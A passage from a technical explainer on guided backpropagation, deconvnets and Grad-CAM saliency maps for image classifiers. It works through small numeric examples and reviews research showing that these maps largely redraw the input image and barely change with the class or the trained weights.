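Raising the second pixel from 1 to 1.1 raises B to 1.1 and leaves C switched off. The logit of class 1 drops from 0 to −0.2 and the logit of class 2 from 3 to 2.9, matching the gradients of −2 and −1. The guided maps are zero at that pixel, and the deconvnet's map for class 1 has the wrong sign at both pixels.

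Software commonly rescales each map to its own brightest point before displaying it. This makes the guided maps for the two classes identical, and neither shows that the second pixel lowers the score. More generally, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, a 2017 paper that proposed a rival method, points out that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet can both miss inputs that count against the output. These inputs may matter most to an engineer debugging a misclassified image, since something in the image lowered the correct class's score.

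In this small network, a second guided pass can recover the missing information. Starting the pass with −1 instead of 1 at the logit of class 1 changes the signals to (−1, 2, −3). The guided rule keeps only B's signal, which gives (0, 2). Subtracting this from the first guided map gives (1, 0) − (0, 2) = (1, −2), the true gradient. This works because the network has only one layer of ReLUs. In a deeper network, a unit may raise the score by damping a second unit that would have lowered it. The guided signal is negative at the second unit, so it stops there and never reaches the first unit along that route.

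*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) rewrites the rule to show more clearly how selective it is. The rewritten rule multiplies each unit's activation by the backward signal arriving at it and passes the signal on only if the product is above a threshold. With the threshold at zero, this is guided backpropagation. The product is a rough estimate of the unit's contribution to the score. For class 1, the three products are 2, −2 and 0, which add up to the logit, but guided backpropagation uses only the unit whose product is 2.

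### Max-pooling switches and the network without them

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window but discards its position. To reverse this step, Zeiler and Fergus recorded these positions during the forward pass and called the records switches. For the black bar in the first section, the switch for the first window records that the largest value was in the second position, so the backward signal returns there. Switches differ from image to image, so they give each projection the layout of the photograph it came from.

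They also appear to be almost the only way the photograph affects the deconvnet's picture, according to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). Without pooling, the method produces average features instead of an explanation of one image. For example, the two-pixel network has no pooling, and its deconvnet result for class 1, (−2, 3), used only the weights, so every image would give the same result.

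Springenberg and colleagues ran into this difficulty because their network had no pooling. To find out which parts of a convolutional classifier were necessary, they had replaced each max-pooling layer with a convolution that moves two positions at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, their best small network of this kind had an error rate of 9.08%, against 9.31% for a similar network with pooling. A version for ImageNet, with 12 convolutional layers and fewer than ten million weights, misclassified 41.2% of validation images. This was close to the 40.7% of AlexNet, which had six times as many weights.

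They then used the deconvnet to see what this network had learned. For the first three layers, it produced recognisable patterns without switches or an input image. For higher layers, it produced no sharp structure. Their explanation was that an early filter responds to one pattern, which the method can draw, while a later filter responds to many different-looking things and has no single best image. A picture of a later filter therefore needs information from a particular photograph. Guided backpropagation gets this information from which ReLUs were on, since that depends on the image.

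Nie and colleagues argue that switches and ReLUs can stand in for one another because the largest unit in a pooling window usually had a positive input, so sending signals only to that unit has nearly the same effect as the condition $y>0$. The match is imperfect, because a positive unit can have a larger neighbour in its window, and a window can contain no positive units. They suggest that this mismatch may cause the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

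The evidence for the new method consisted of pictures. For filters in the sixth and ninth convolutional layers (conv6 and conv9), Springenberg and colleagues displayed guided maps for the ten ImageNet patches that activated each filter most. By the receptive-field formula from the first section, a unit in conv6 can depend on a region 67 pixels wide and one in conv9 on a region 131 pixels wide, so the pictures show fairly large parts of a scene.

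The deconvnet needs switches from max-pooling layers, so for a direct comparison "Striving for Simplicity" replaced the stride in the trained network with max-pooling. It then visualised the strongest activation near the top of the network with all three methods. Guided backpropagation looked equally good with and without switches. The deconvnet failed completely without them, and its images were still less sharp than guided backpropagation's when it had them. This comparison might have been unfair to the deconvnet, since the network had not been trained with pooling. The paper therefore repeated it on CaffeNet, a classifier that had been trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner images.

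Springenberg and colleagues judged the results by eye, using four photographs for each comparison near the top of their own network. They did not measure whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the classifier. A method that only traced the outlines in a photograph would have done well in these comparisons, and Nie and colleagues later proved that guided backpropagation does something close to this in networks with random weights.

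Mahendran and Vedaldi studied the same rule under the name DeSaliNet. They tested eight variants, one for each combination of three yes-or-no choices: whether to use the pooling switches or put each signal in the centre of its window, whether to apply the condition $y>0$, and whether to apply the condition $R>0$. The object's edges were visible only in variants with $R>0$. Adding $y>0$ made the images much sharper, while the switches improved them only slightly. Guided backpropagation without switches produced arguably crisper images than the deconvnet with them.

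They also tested whether sharper maps were better at finding the object. They used each map as the starting point for an automatic tool that cuts the foreground out of a photograph, and compared the results with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 ImageNet images. The score is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the area they cover together.

| Starting map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
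|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 57.07% | 56.33% |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57% | 56.25% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26% | 48.16% |
| A fixed blob in the middle of the image | 46.27% | 46.27% |

Guided backpropagation's sharper maps did no better on this task than the noisy-looking gradient map. Part of the reason may be the cutting tool, which seemed to work better with diffuse maps than with ones that concentrate on outlines. The deconvnet barely improved on a blob that ignores the image.

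### Where to start and how to display the result

An engineer can start the backward pass from a single unit, a whole layer or a logit, and this choice determines which part of the network the picture describes.

To start from a unit, the software runs the image forward to that unit's layer, sets every other activation in the layer to zero and sends the remaining one back. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, did this for the nine validation images that most strongly activated each feature map of a 50-layer classifier. One feature map in the last group of layers responded to photographs of men in suits, many of which could have been wedding pictures. Because the guided maps concentrated on the collars, Chu and colleagues concluded that the feature map was not necessarily detecting weddings. This is a sensible use of the method, because it was already clear from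 the nine images that the unit responded to something in them, and the guided maps were needed only to suggest which part.

Starting from a whole layer means sending all its activations back together, which produces a feature response map. This addresses a limitation that Zeiler and Fergus noted in their own method, which is that projecting a single activation doesn't show the layer's joint activity. But the map isn't specific to any one unit or class. In the two-pixel example, the hidden activations (2, 1, 0) lead back to 2×(1, 0) + 1×(0, 1) + 0×(−1, 1) = (2, 1), which is the input image. The match is exact only because filters A and B copy the pixels. Still, a picture built from everything a layer has detected is likely to resemble the photograph, regardless of how the classifier uses what the layer detected.

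Starting from one logit produces a map for one class. To see why the network preferred class 2 to class 1, an engineer can instead start from the difference between the two logits. The output weights are then (2, −1, 1) − (1, −2, 3) = (1, 1, −2), and the guided map is (1, 1). The second pixel now appears because brightening it lowers the class 2 logit less than the class 1 logit. Subtracting the guided maps of the two classes gives (1, 0), which omits the second pixel. With true gradients, both procedures give (1, 1) because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. This does not hold for the guided rule, so an engineer who wants to compare two classes should start from the difference between their logits.

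A guided map can contain negative values, so turning it into a picture requires choosing how to display them. The rule blocks negative signals at every ReLU, but the last step back to the pixels multiplies by filter weights, some of which are negative. If the two-pixel image were (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), all three filters would be active and the guided map for class 1 would be (−2, 3). Displaying absolute values gives (2, 3), with both pixels bright, while displaying only positive values gives (0, 3), and the first pixel disappears.

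For colour images, the three values at each pixel must also be combined into one. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on how to do this. They tried ten ways, including sums, maxima and versions that discard negative values first, and reported the one that scored best for each method. They also tried applying the guided rule only to the ReLUs in the convolutional layers and applying it to every ReLU in the network. An engineer debugging a classifier has no ground truth for making these choices, and should at least keep them fixed when comparing pictures. Comparisons between classes also need a common brightness scale, or a weak map will look as strong as a strong one.

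### Residual connections and other activation functions

Many networks built since VGG are residual networks, or ResNets, in which a shortcut carries the input of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the output. The guided rule applies to them unchanged. In the backward pass, the addition sends the same signal along both routes, and the results add up at the group's input. The shortcut usually has no ReLU of its own, but in a standard ResNet a ReLU follows each addition, and the rule removes negative signals there.

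Shortcuts also let researchers follow a feature map through several groups of layers, because each group adds to the maps it receives. Chu and colleagues followed one map and found that the nine images that activated it most strongly included one of a tandem bicycle at the first group, six at the second and all nine at the third.

Grün and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, whose error rates fall in that order from 41.8% to 23.4%. The guided maps became more sharply focused as the error rate fell, and Grün and colleagues suggested that such maps can help explain why some architectures perform better. However, they showed results for only two photographs, one of a wombat and one of a space shuttle. The networks also differ in filter size, stride and depth, any of which could sharpen the maps without making the classifier more accurate.

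Activation functions other than the ReLU cause more trouble. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. Of the networks it tested, EfficientNet uses SiLU (also known as Swish), which multiplies its input by a number that rises gradually from 0 to 1, and ViT-Base uses a similar function called GELU. Neither has a sharp boundary between on and off. Their slopes are slightly negative for inputs below about −1.28 for SiLU and −0.75 for GELU, so multiplying by the slope can turn a positive signal negative. It therefore matters whether the software checks the signal's sign before or after this multiplication, which it doesn't with a ReLU, and the original rule doesn't specify which to do.

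Software can hide this problem. Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods for PyTorch, implements guided backpropagation by finding the model's ReLU modules and changing their backward step. If the programmer wrote the ReLU as a function call instead of a module, or used SiLU, the search finds nothing to change, and the code returns the ordinary gradient labelled as guided backpropagation. In a network that mixes ReLU modules with other activations, the result would be a mixture of the two. The documentation warns about function calls, but the code does not check for them. In the forum thread *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*, a user who got an uninformative picture for a photograph of skin cancer suspected this cause after noticing that the network contained no ReLUs.

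*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) modifies the backward pass in a way that works for all three activations. It replaces the slope with a soft gate, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $y$. For a ReLU the rule is

$$T = R\cdot\Phi(y/\tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ sets how gradual the gate is. Units just below the threshold then contribute a little. With $\tau = 1$, the gates in the two-pixel example are 0.98, 0.84 and 0.16, and the map for class 1 is about (0.50, −1.21). This isn't a true gradient either, but it retains the sign of the second pixel because the rule places no condition on $R$.

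### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation maps are sharp, but they change little when a different class is chosen. The class activation maps in the previous section are specific to a class, but they are coarse and work only for some architectures. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) removed the restriction on architecture and then combined the two kinds of map.

Grad-CAM uses ordinary backpropagation, but stops at the last convolutional layer. For class $c$ it averages the gradient over each feature map $A_k$ to get one weight per map:

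$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and discards negative totals:

$$L_c(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c\, A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

In a network suited to class activation maps, $\alpha_k^c$ equals the class activation map weight up to a constant factor. The software then smoothly enlarges the resulting map to the image's size.

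Suppose the last layer has two feature maps with three positions each. The first map is (4, 0, 0) and responds to a cat on the left, and the second is (0, 0, 2) and responds to a dog on the right. If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is (2, 0, −2) and the Grad-CAM map is (2, 0, 0). If the weights for "dog" are −1 and 0.5, the sum is (−4, 0, 1) and the map is (0, 0, 1).

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. If the Grad-CAM maps were (2, 0, 0) for the cat and (0, 0, 1) for the dog, and the guided map were (3, 1, 3) for both, the products would be (6, 0, 0) for the cat and (0, 0, 3) for the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues got roughly this result with a photograph of a dog and a cat. The guided maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were nearly identical and showed both animals, but the combined picture for "tiger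 cat" showed only the cat, with its stripes, ears and eyes in fine detail. When they used the deconvnet instead of guided backpropagation, the pictures were similar but noisier.

In such a product, the difference between the classes comes almost entirely from Grad-CAM, which works on the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer. The fine detail comes from the guided map, which was much the same for both classes. The picture is therefore evidence that the cat's region of the image raised the score for "tiger cat", but much weaker evidence that the stripes did, even though a viewer notices the stripes most.

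Grad-CAM locates objects much more accurately when it discards negative totals. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted region and counted how often the class or the location was wrong on ImageNet. The error was 59.65% with the standard method and 74.98% when they kept the negative values, which tend to belong to other objects in the scene.

Replacing the true gradients in Grad-CAM with guided ones lowered the error slightly, to 59.14%, but made the maps less class-specific. Most ImageNet photographs contain only one labelled kind of object, so a map that highlights the main object regardless of the class can score well on this test. Using the deconvnet's rule raised the error to 83.95%.

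Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them produces a map of the regions that count against a class. For "cat" in the three-position example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the map becomes (0, 0, 2), which marks the dog. An engineer can use this map to look for evidence discarded by guided backpropagation.

The user also chooses the layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located objects progressively less well in earlier layers. Sometimes the weighted sum is negative everywhere, which leaves the Grad-CAM map blank. Guided Grad-CAM is then blank too, even if the guided backpropagation map is detailed. Arras and colleagues excluded cases with blank Grad-CAM maps from their analysis.

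## Why guided backpropagation redraws the input image

The guided maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" in the previous section both showed the dog and the cat. Nie and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave a trained VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and compared maps for the highest-scoring class with maps for two classes picked at random. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, but the guided and deconvnet maps hardly changed. Guided backpropagation therefore has low class sensitivity, which is the degree to which a map changes with the class being explained. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the method largely reconstructing the input image, which is the same for every class. They proved a version of this for a small network with random weights, and used approximations to extend it to deeper and trained networks.

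### Three maps as sums of filters

The network in the proof has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All its weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The network is untrained, so it has not learned to recognise any objects.

Let $x_j$ be the $j$-th patch of the image $x$, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $v_{ij}$ the weight that connects filter $i$'s unit at patch $j$ to the logit of class $k$. A lemma gives one formula for all three maps:

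$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{j} D_j^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_{ij})\, g_{ij}\, w_i$$

Here $D_j^T$ puts a patch-sized block of numbers back at patch $j$'s position, and $Z_k$ rescales the result for display. Each method therefore adds up weighted copies of the filters at every patch. The two-pixel network in the previous section is a case with only one patch.

The factor $h$ is the condition on the backward signal. For the gradient, $h(v)=v$, and for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, $h(v)=\max(0,v)$. The factor $g_{ij}$ is the condition on the forward input. For the gradient and guided backpropagation, it is 1 if $w_i\cdot x_j>0$, meaning the filter fires on the patch, and 0 otherwise. For the deconvnet, it is always 1.

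### Why the filters add up to the patch

With many filters, the inner sum is close to $N$ times the average of its terms. The weights $v_{ij}$ are independent of the filters, so this average equals the average of $h(v)$ times the average of $g\,w$.

Filters can be pictured as arrows pointing in random directions, with the patch as another arrow. A filter fires if it points into the half of the space that faces the patch. Among the filters that fire, those that lean to one side are as common as those that lean to the other, so their sideways parts cancel. Their parts along the patch are all positive and add up. With eight filters pointing in the eight compass directions and a patch pointing north, only the north, north-east and north-west filters fire, and their sum points exactly north. For Gaussian filters the average is

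$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\;\mathbb{1}[w\cdot x_j>0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

The average of $\max(0,v)$ is also $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4c$. The sum at each patch is therefore roughly $\frac{Nc^2}{2\pi}\,x_j/\lVert x_j\rVert$, which doesn't depend on the class.

| | Average of $h(v)$ | Average of $g\,w$ | Picture from a wide random layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Points along the patch | Noise |
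| Deconvnet | $0.4c$ | 0 | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | $0.4c$ | Points along the patch | The patch's direction |

The gradient uses the filters that fire, but multiplies them by positive and negative weights that cancel on average. The deconvnet's multipliers do not cancel, but it includes every filter, and filters pointing in all directions average to zero. Only guided backpropagation avoids both kinds of cancellation. Nie and colleagues show in one theorem that $s_k(x)\approx x$ for every class $k$ if $N$ is large enough, and in another that the gradient and deconvnet maps approach Gaussian noise.

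The number of filters needed grows with their size. For a filter with $m$ weights, the average is within $\epsilon$ of its expected value once $N$ is of the order of $m/\epsilon^2$. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that getting the error below 0.1 takes at most about 1,000 filters. A direct calculation with $c=1$ gives a similar figure, about 1,300. An error of 0.1 isn't a very demanding target, since the average itself has a length of only 0.4.

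VGG-16's first layer has only 64 filters, but each pixel lies in nine overlapping patches, whose errors partly cancel. A fully connected layer would need far more units, because each unit acts as a filter over the whole image. For a colour image 224 pixels wide, the same calculation gives about 7.5 million units.

### What the corrected proof supports

Nie and colleagues credit Leon Sixt with finding an error in their proof of the main theorem. In the corrected proof, the averaging recovers each patch's direction, $x_j/\lVert x_j\rVert$, but not its length. Concluding that $s_k(x)\approx x$ requires the further assumption that all patches have the same length.

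Photographs do not satisfy this assumption, since a patch of shadow has a much smaller norm than a patch of bright sky. For example, the row of pixels (3, 4, 0.3, 0.4) can be cut into the patches (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). Both have the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the recovered row is (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8), and its dark half is now as bright as its bright half. If the patches overlap, each pixel keeps its sign, but its value is multiplied by the sum of $1/\lVert x_j\rVert$ over the patches $x_j$ that contain it.

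The corrected proof therefore supports a weaker claim than the theorem's formula suggests. In a wide random network, guided backpropagation redraws the pattern within each small area but evens out differences in brightness between areas. This makes little difference for debugging, because a brightness-adjusted copy of the photograph contains no more information about the class than an exact copy.

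### From random to trained networks

Nie and colleagues argue that in deeper random networks, the signals arriving at the first layer's units behave like the random weights $v_{ij}$, which are independent, Gaussian and centred on zero. The small network's analysis would then apply at any depth. Their argument is approximate because it ignores each unit's influence on whether the units above it fire. That influence is tiny for any one pair of units, but it can add up across a layer. It also strengthens the signals to units that fired strongly, whose filters most resemble the patch, so the approximation probably understates how well a deep random network recovers the image.

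The proof assumes random weights, so the argument for trained networks is less rigorous. It has two steps, the first of which concerns the convolutional layers. Trained filters point in a limited range of directions, and image patches that point away from all of them activate none. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out there. Later layers remove more, which leaves a partial copy of the image.

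The second step is meant to explain why this partial copy is the same for every class. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random from VGG-16's first fully connected layer and plotted a histogram of the weights entering each. The histograms looked alike, both roughly Gaussian with a small spread. From this they inferred that guided maps started from any two units in the layer would be almost the same picture, $F(x)$. The map for a logit is a sum of these pictures with non-negative multipliers, and rescaling for display removes the total, which leaves

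$$s_k(x) \approx F(x) \quad\text{for every class } k$$

Similar histograms only weakly support this inference. The weights (1, −2, 3) and (3, 1, −2) have identical histograms but give different weighted sums. The inference also requires the weights to be arranged almost at random, so that the averaging works as it does in an untrained network. Two units out of 4,096 cannot establish that, and the case for trained networks rests mainly on experiments.

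Training may also remove more of the image in some architectures than in others. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared pretrained convolutional layers with random ones, using probes to measure how well a layer's input patches can be recovered from its output. The difference varied across models. The probes measure what a layer retains, not what a guided map displays, but the results are a reason not to assume that every trained network filters an image as VGG-16 does.

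### Tests on random and partly trained networks

Nie and colleagues first compared two untrained networks on the tabby photograph. The convolutional network had 256 filters, each 7 pixels wide with a stride of 2, and the fully connected network had 4,096 hidden units. Only the guided backpropagation map from the convolutional network showed the cat. The other five maps looked like noise.

They then made both networks wider, shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected one to keep the computation manageable. More units made the fully connected network's guided map clearer, but even with 70,000 hidden units it was not as clear as the map from a convolutional network with 64 filters. The estimate of $m/\epsilon^2$ does not predict this, because the fully connected network had almost six units per input value, while the convolutional network had fewer than half as many filters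 as weights in each filter. Much of the discrepancy probably arises because the convolutional network's patches overlap, so each pixel lies in about 12 of them and gets about 12 separate estimates.

Adding max-pooling to the random convolutional network made the cat visible in the deconvnet's map too, as the theory predicted. In an untrained VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the photograph in fine detail. The trained VGG-16 gave a cleaner guided map with some of the background missing. The trained filters had, in a sense, selected the patches that remained, but they selected the same ones for every class, so a viewer could easily mistake the cleaner map for attention to the object.

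To find out which layers do the selecting, Nie and colleagues built versions of VGG-16 with only some of its trained weights:

| Trained weights | Guided map |
|---|---|
| Up to a given convolutional layer, random above it | Loses more of the image as more convolutional layers are trained |
| All convolutional layers, random fully connected layers | Almost the same as in the fully trained network |
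| All except the first convolutional layer | Blurry |
| All except the first layer of the third block | Clean, but with much of the background |
| All except the first layer of the fifth block | Clean, without the background |

The fully connected layers combine the detected features into class scores, so a map that barely depends on them can reveal little about why one class scored higher than another. The next section describes a more systematic test of parameter sensitivity by Adebayo and colleagues. The table also shows that the earliest layers affect the map most. The maps look like the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour, similar to the filter in the first section, but guided backpropagation also drops some background patches that the edge detector keeps.

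To measure class sensitivity, Nie and colleagues made maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and computed the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, in both random and trained VGG-16 networks. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation. The guided map also barely changed when an adversarial alteration changed the network's answer for a panda image, a test discussed in a later section.

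These distances show that guided maps do not depend on the class, but they don't show that gradient maps identify the right pixels for it. In the random network, the gradient maps for two classes are far apart because they are different patterns of noise. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) applies a stricter test, calling a method class-discriminative if it highlights the correct object in an image that contains several. It reports that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet fail this test.

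### How much of the picture comes from the forward pass

Two years before the random-weight proof, Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed that the choice of unit barely affected such maps. They passed one photograph of a house through AlexNet and recorded which ReLUs were on and where each pooling window had its maximum. Keeping this record fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The resulting maps hardly differed, especially when the pass started from the class logits, and they all picked out the same foreground object.

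They also measured how much of an image this record contains by training networks to reconstruct photographs from a layer's output and the ReLU record, the pooling record or both. With both, the reconstruction error was 46% lower than with the ReLU record alone and 15% lower than with the pooling record alone. The ReLU record contains only where filters were active, and the pooling record contains only which position in each window had the highest value, so neither includes the strength of any activation.

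Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a property of the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. Replacing the strengths with random values while keeping the phases leaves the edges recognisable. Similarly, the ReLU and pooling records can preserve an object's outline even when the backward signal is random.

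This complicates the usual way of explaining a unit, in which an engineer finds the images that activate it most and makes a guided map for each. The images are informative because the engineer selected them for that unit. The maps add much less, since another unit in the same layer could give almost the same map for the same image. In a convolutional layer, even the location of the bright area can be misleading, because the map is confined to the unit's receptive field whatever the unit detects. Images synthesised from noise do not have this problem, because the search begins without a photograph and the ReLU and pooling records change as the image does.

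Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the true gradient also depended only weakly on the chosen unit, which seems to contradict the large distances in Nie and colleagues' experiment. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi judged pictures by eye, while Nie and colleagues computed differences pixel by pixel. Two gradient maps can concentrate on the same object and look alike, yet differ at most pixels. An object highlighted by the gradient therefore does not necessarily support the chosen class, because the network may only have responded to it in the forward pass.

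### When positive signals all end up in one direction

Several other methods that modify the backward pass also produce much the same picture for every class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proves why this happens for an important group of them, including deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods divide a class score among the units of each layer in proportion to their positive contributions. Each backward step multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole pass is a long product of such matrices.

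The product tends towards a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. A two-by-two example shows how quickly this can happen:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}$$

If the two columns are the maps for two classes over two pixels, one layer gives clearly different maps, (2, 1) and (1, 2). After three layers the maps are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which are almost the same once scaled for display. The cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.8 to 0.997.

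The theorem takes a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ that settles towards a limit, and shows that

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = \bar c\,\gamma^{T}$$

for some vectors $\bar c$ and $\gamma$. Whatever signal $v$ enters at the top, the result is $(\gamma^T v)\,\bar c$, so the class can change only the size and sign of the picture. The theorem excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles.

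The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Each new column is a non-negative combination of the old ones, so it lies within the cone they span, and the widest angle cannot grow. The angle must shrink to zero, because otherwise the limiting matrix would be one of the excluded kinds. In simulations with matrices of VGG-16's sizes, Sixt and colleagues found that seven multiplications could be enough to make the columns identical up to rounding error. Real convolutions converge more slowly because each filter mixes only nearby positions.

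Guided backpropagation does not meet the theorem's conditions. It multiplies by the filters' actual weights, many of which are negative. It also sets negative values in the backward signal to zero, so the pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge this, say that the method fails differently, and cite the random-weight analysis as the explanation.

Their measurements nevertheless included guided backpropagation. They replaced the backward signal near the top of a network with two random vectors, propagated both back to the early layers, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results. Over 200 images with five random vectors each, nearly all the modified methods, including guided backpropagation, reached at least 0.99. In a separate test, they compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity score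 that is 1 for identical pictures. The methods that had converged scored close to 1. The others scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so even the class-sensitive methods gave maps with a good deal in common.

DeepLIFT was the only modified method that clearly avoided the problem. It compares each activation with its value on a reference input, such as a blurred image, and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that discarding negative signals, or keeping them separate from positive ones, destroys the class information.

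Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why researchers took so long to notice. Nobody knows what the correct explanation of a prediction looks like, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange map. The standard datasets mostly show one labelled object per image, so a map that always outlines the main object looks right. And they think that for some applications it may not matter much if a map ignores the later layers. In brain scans, for example, local low-level features are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease, and there is no conflicting evidence. They also cite an earlier finding that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape, and classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The modified methods mostly highlight contours, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they show what drove the decision.

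### Alignment without random weights

A more recent explanation puts guided backpropagation and the non-negative methods in one family, called the Negative Filtering Rule. These methods filter out negative signals on the backward pass and use only the weights of units that were active on the forward pass. The backward signal then lines up with the forward activations layer by layer, a process called cascade alignment. This explanation does not require matrices without negative entries.

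For guided backpropagation, a short calculation shows how this works. Let $a$ be the activations entering a layer, and suppose that its units have no added constants, so that $y_i = w_i\cdot a$. The guided rule allows only signals $c_i \ge 0$, and only for units with $y_i > 0$. The signal sent down is $r=\sum_i c_i w_i$, and

$$r\cdot a = \sum_i c_i\,(w_i\cdot a) = \sum_i c_i\,y_i \;\ge\; 0$$

so $r$ never points away from $a$. At the next ReLU down, the rule deletes the negative entries of $r$. The activations there are never negative, so the deletion cannot lower $r\cdot a$, but it can make $r$ shorter. The angle between the two therefore stays the same or shrinks. At the bottom of the network $a$ is the image itself, which means that the guided map can never point away from the image, whatever the class.

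The gradient has no such tendency. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the dot product of the gradient map and the image equals the logit, so the map points away from the image whenever the logit is negative. In the two-pixel network, where the image was (2, 1), the class 1 logit is 0, so the dot product is 0 for the gradient, compared with 2 for guided backpropagation.

This calculation doesn't require random weights or wide layers, but its conclusion is weaker than the random-weight theorem's. A map can be less than 90 degrees from the image and still barely resemble it, and each multiplication by the filters can widen the angle again. A large positive constant can also disturb the result by making a unit fire on a patch whose dot product with its filter is negative. A close likeness still depends on having many varied filters whose components perpendicular to the patch cancel.

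The two accounts also differ on what the map means. Nie and colleagues conclude that guided maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. On the alignment account, the maps reflect the input information that the model uses to decide. Results from the partly trained networks support a position between the two. Training the convolutional layers changes which patches appear, so the map reveals something about the model. But the same patches appear for every class, so a bright patch has activated some of the network's filters and may have counted for the predicted class, against it or not at all. Dark patches are also ambiguous, because the rule deletes the signals through which a patch lowers the score.

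## Whether the picture depends on the trained model

Nie and colleagues' partly trained networks suggested that guided maps depend on a network's early layers and hardly at all on its late ones. This matters for debugging because many faults lie in what a network has learned. The case against using guided backpropagation to find such faults has three premises:

1. The fault lies in the network's weights or in the data that shaped them.
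2. A picture that stays the same when the weights or the data change cannot reveal the fault.
3. Guided backpropagation's picture stays the same when they change.

If all three are true, guided backpropagation cannot reveal the fault.

The premise that the fault lies in the trained weights holds for corrupted weights, mislabelled data and spurious correlations. It does not hold for unfamiliar inputs, where the weights may be fine and the image causes the trouble, and it holds only partly for a bad architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that a picture that does not depend on the weights may still depend on the architecture and give an engineer some information about it.

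If a picture were identical for every possible set of weights, it would depend on the image alone, and nobody could learn anything about the weights from it. But experiments only show that a trained network and a few altered ones produce similar maps. Similar maps can still differ in details that matter. They may also be correct, if the networks respond to the same parts of the image. Most of the dispute over guided backpropagation is about this difference between identical and similar maps.

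### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests of parameter sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when the learned weights change. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and made a new map after each step until no trained weights were left. In the other test, they randomised a single layer and kept all the others as trained.

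Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five predictions include the correct class 93.9% of the time. They randomised its weights in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, training each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

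They scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1 and compared the maps before and after randomisation using three kinds of score:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest value. They computed it both with the signs and with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, spread and pattern of values in small windows.
- The third score compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

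To check the scores themselves, they compared gradient maps for 50 images with random noise, and all the averages were close to zero.

Randomising the weights changed the gradient map and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change in any of the networks or datasets, however much of the network was random, and randomising single layers left them almost unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues also used a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, and its guided map was "virtually indistinguishable" from the map of the same network with entirely random weights.

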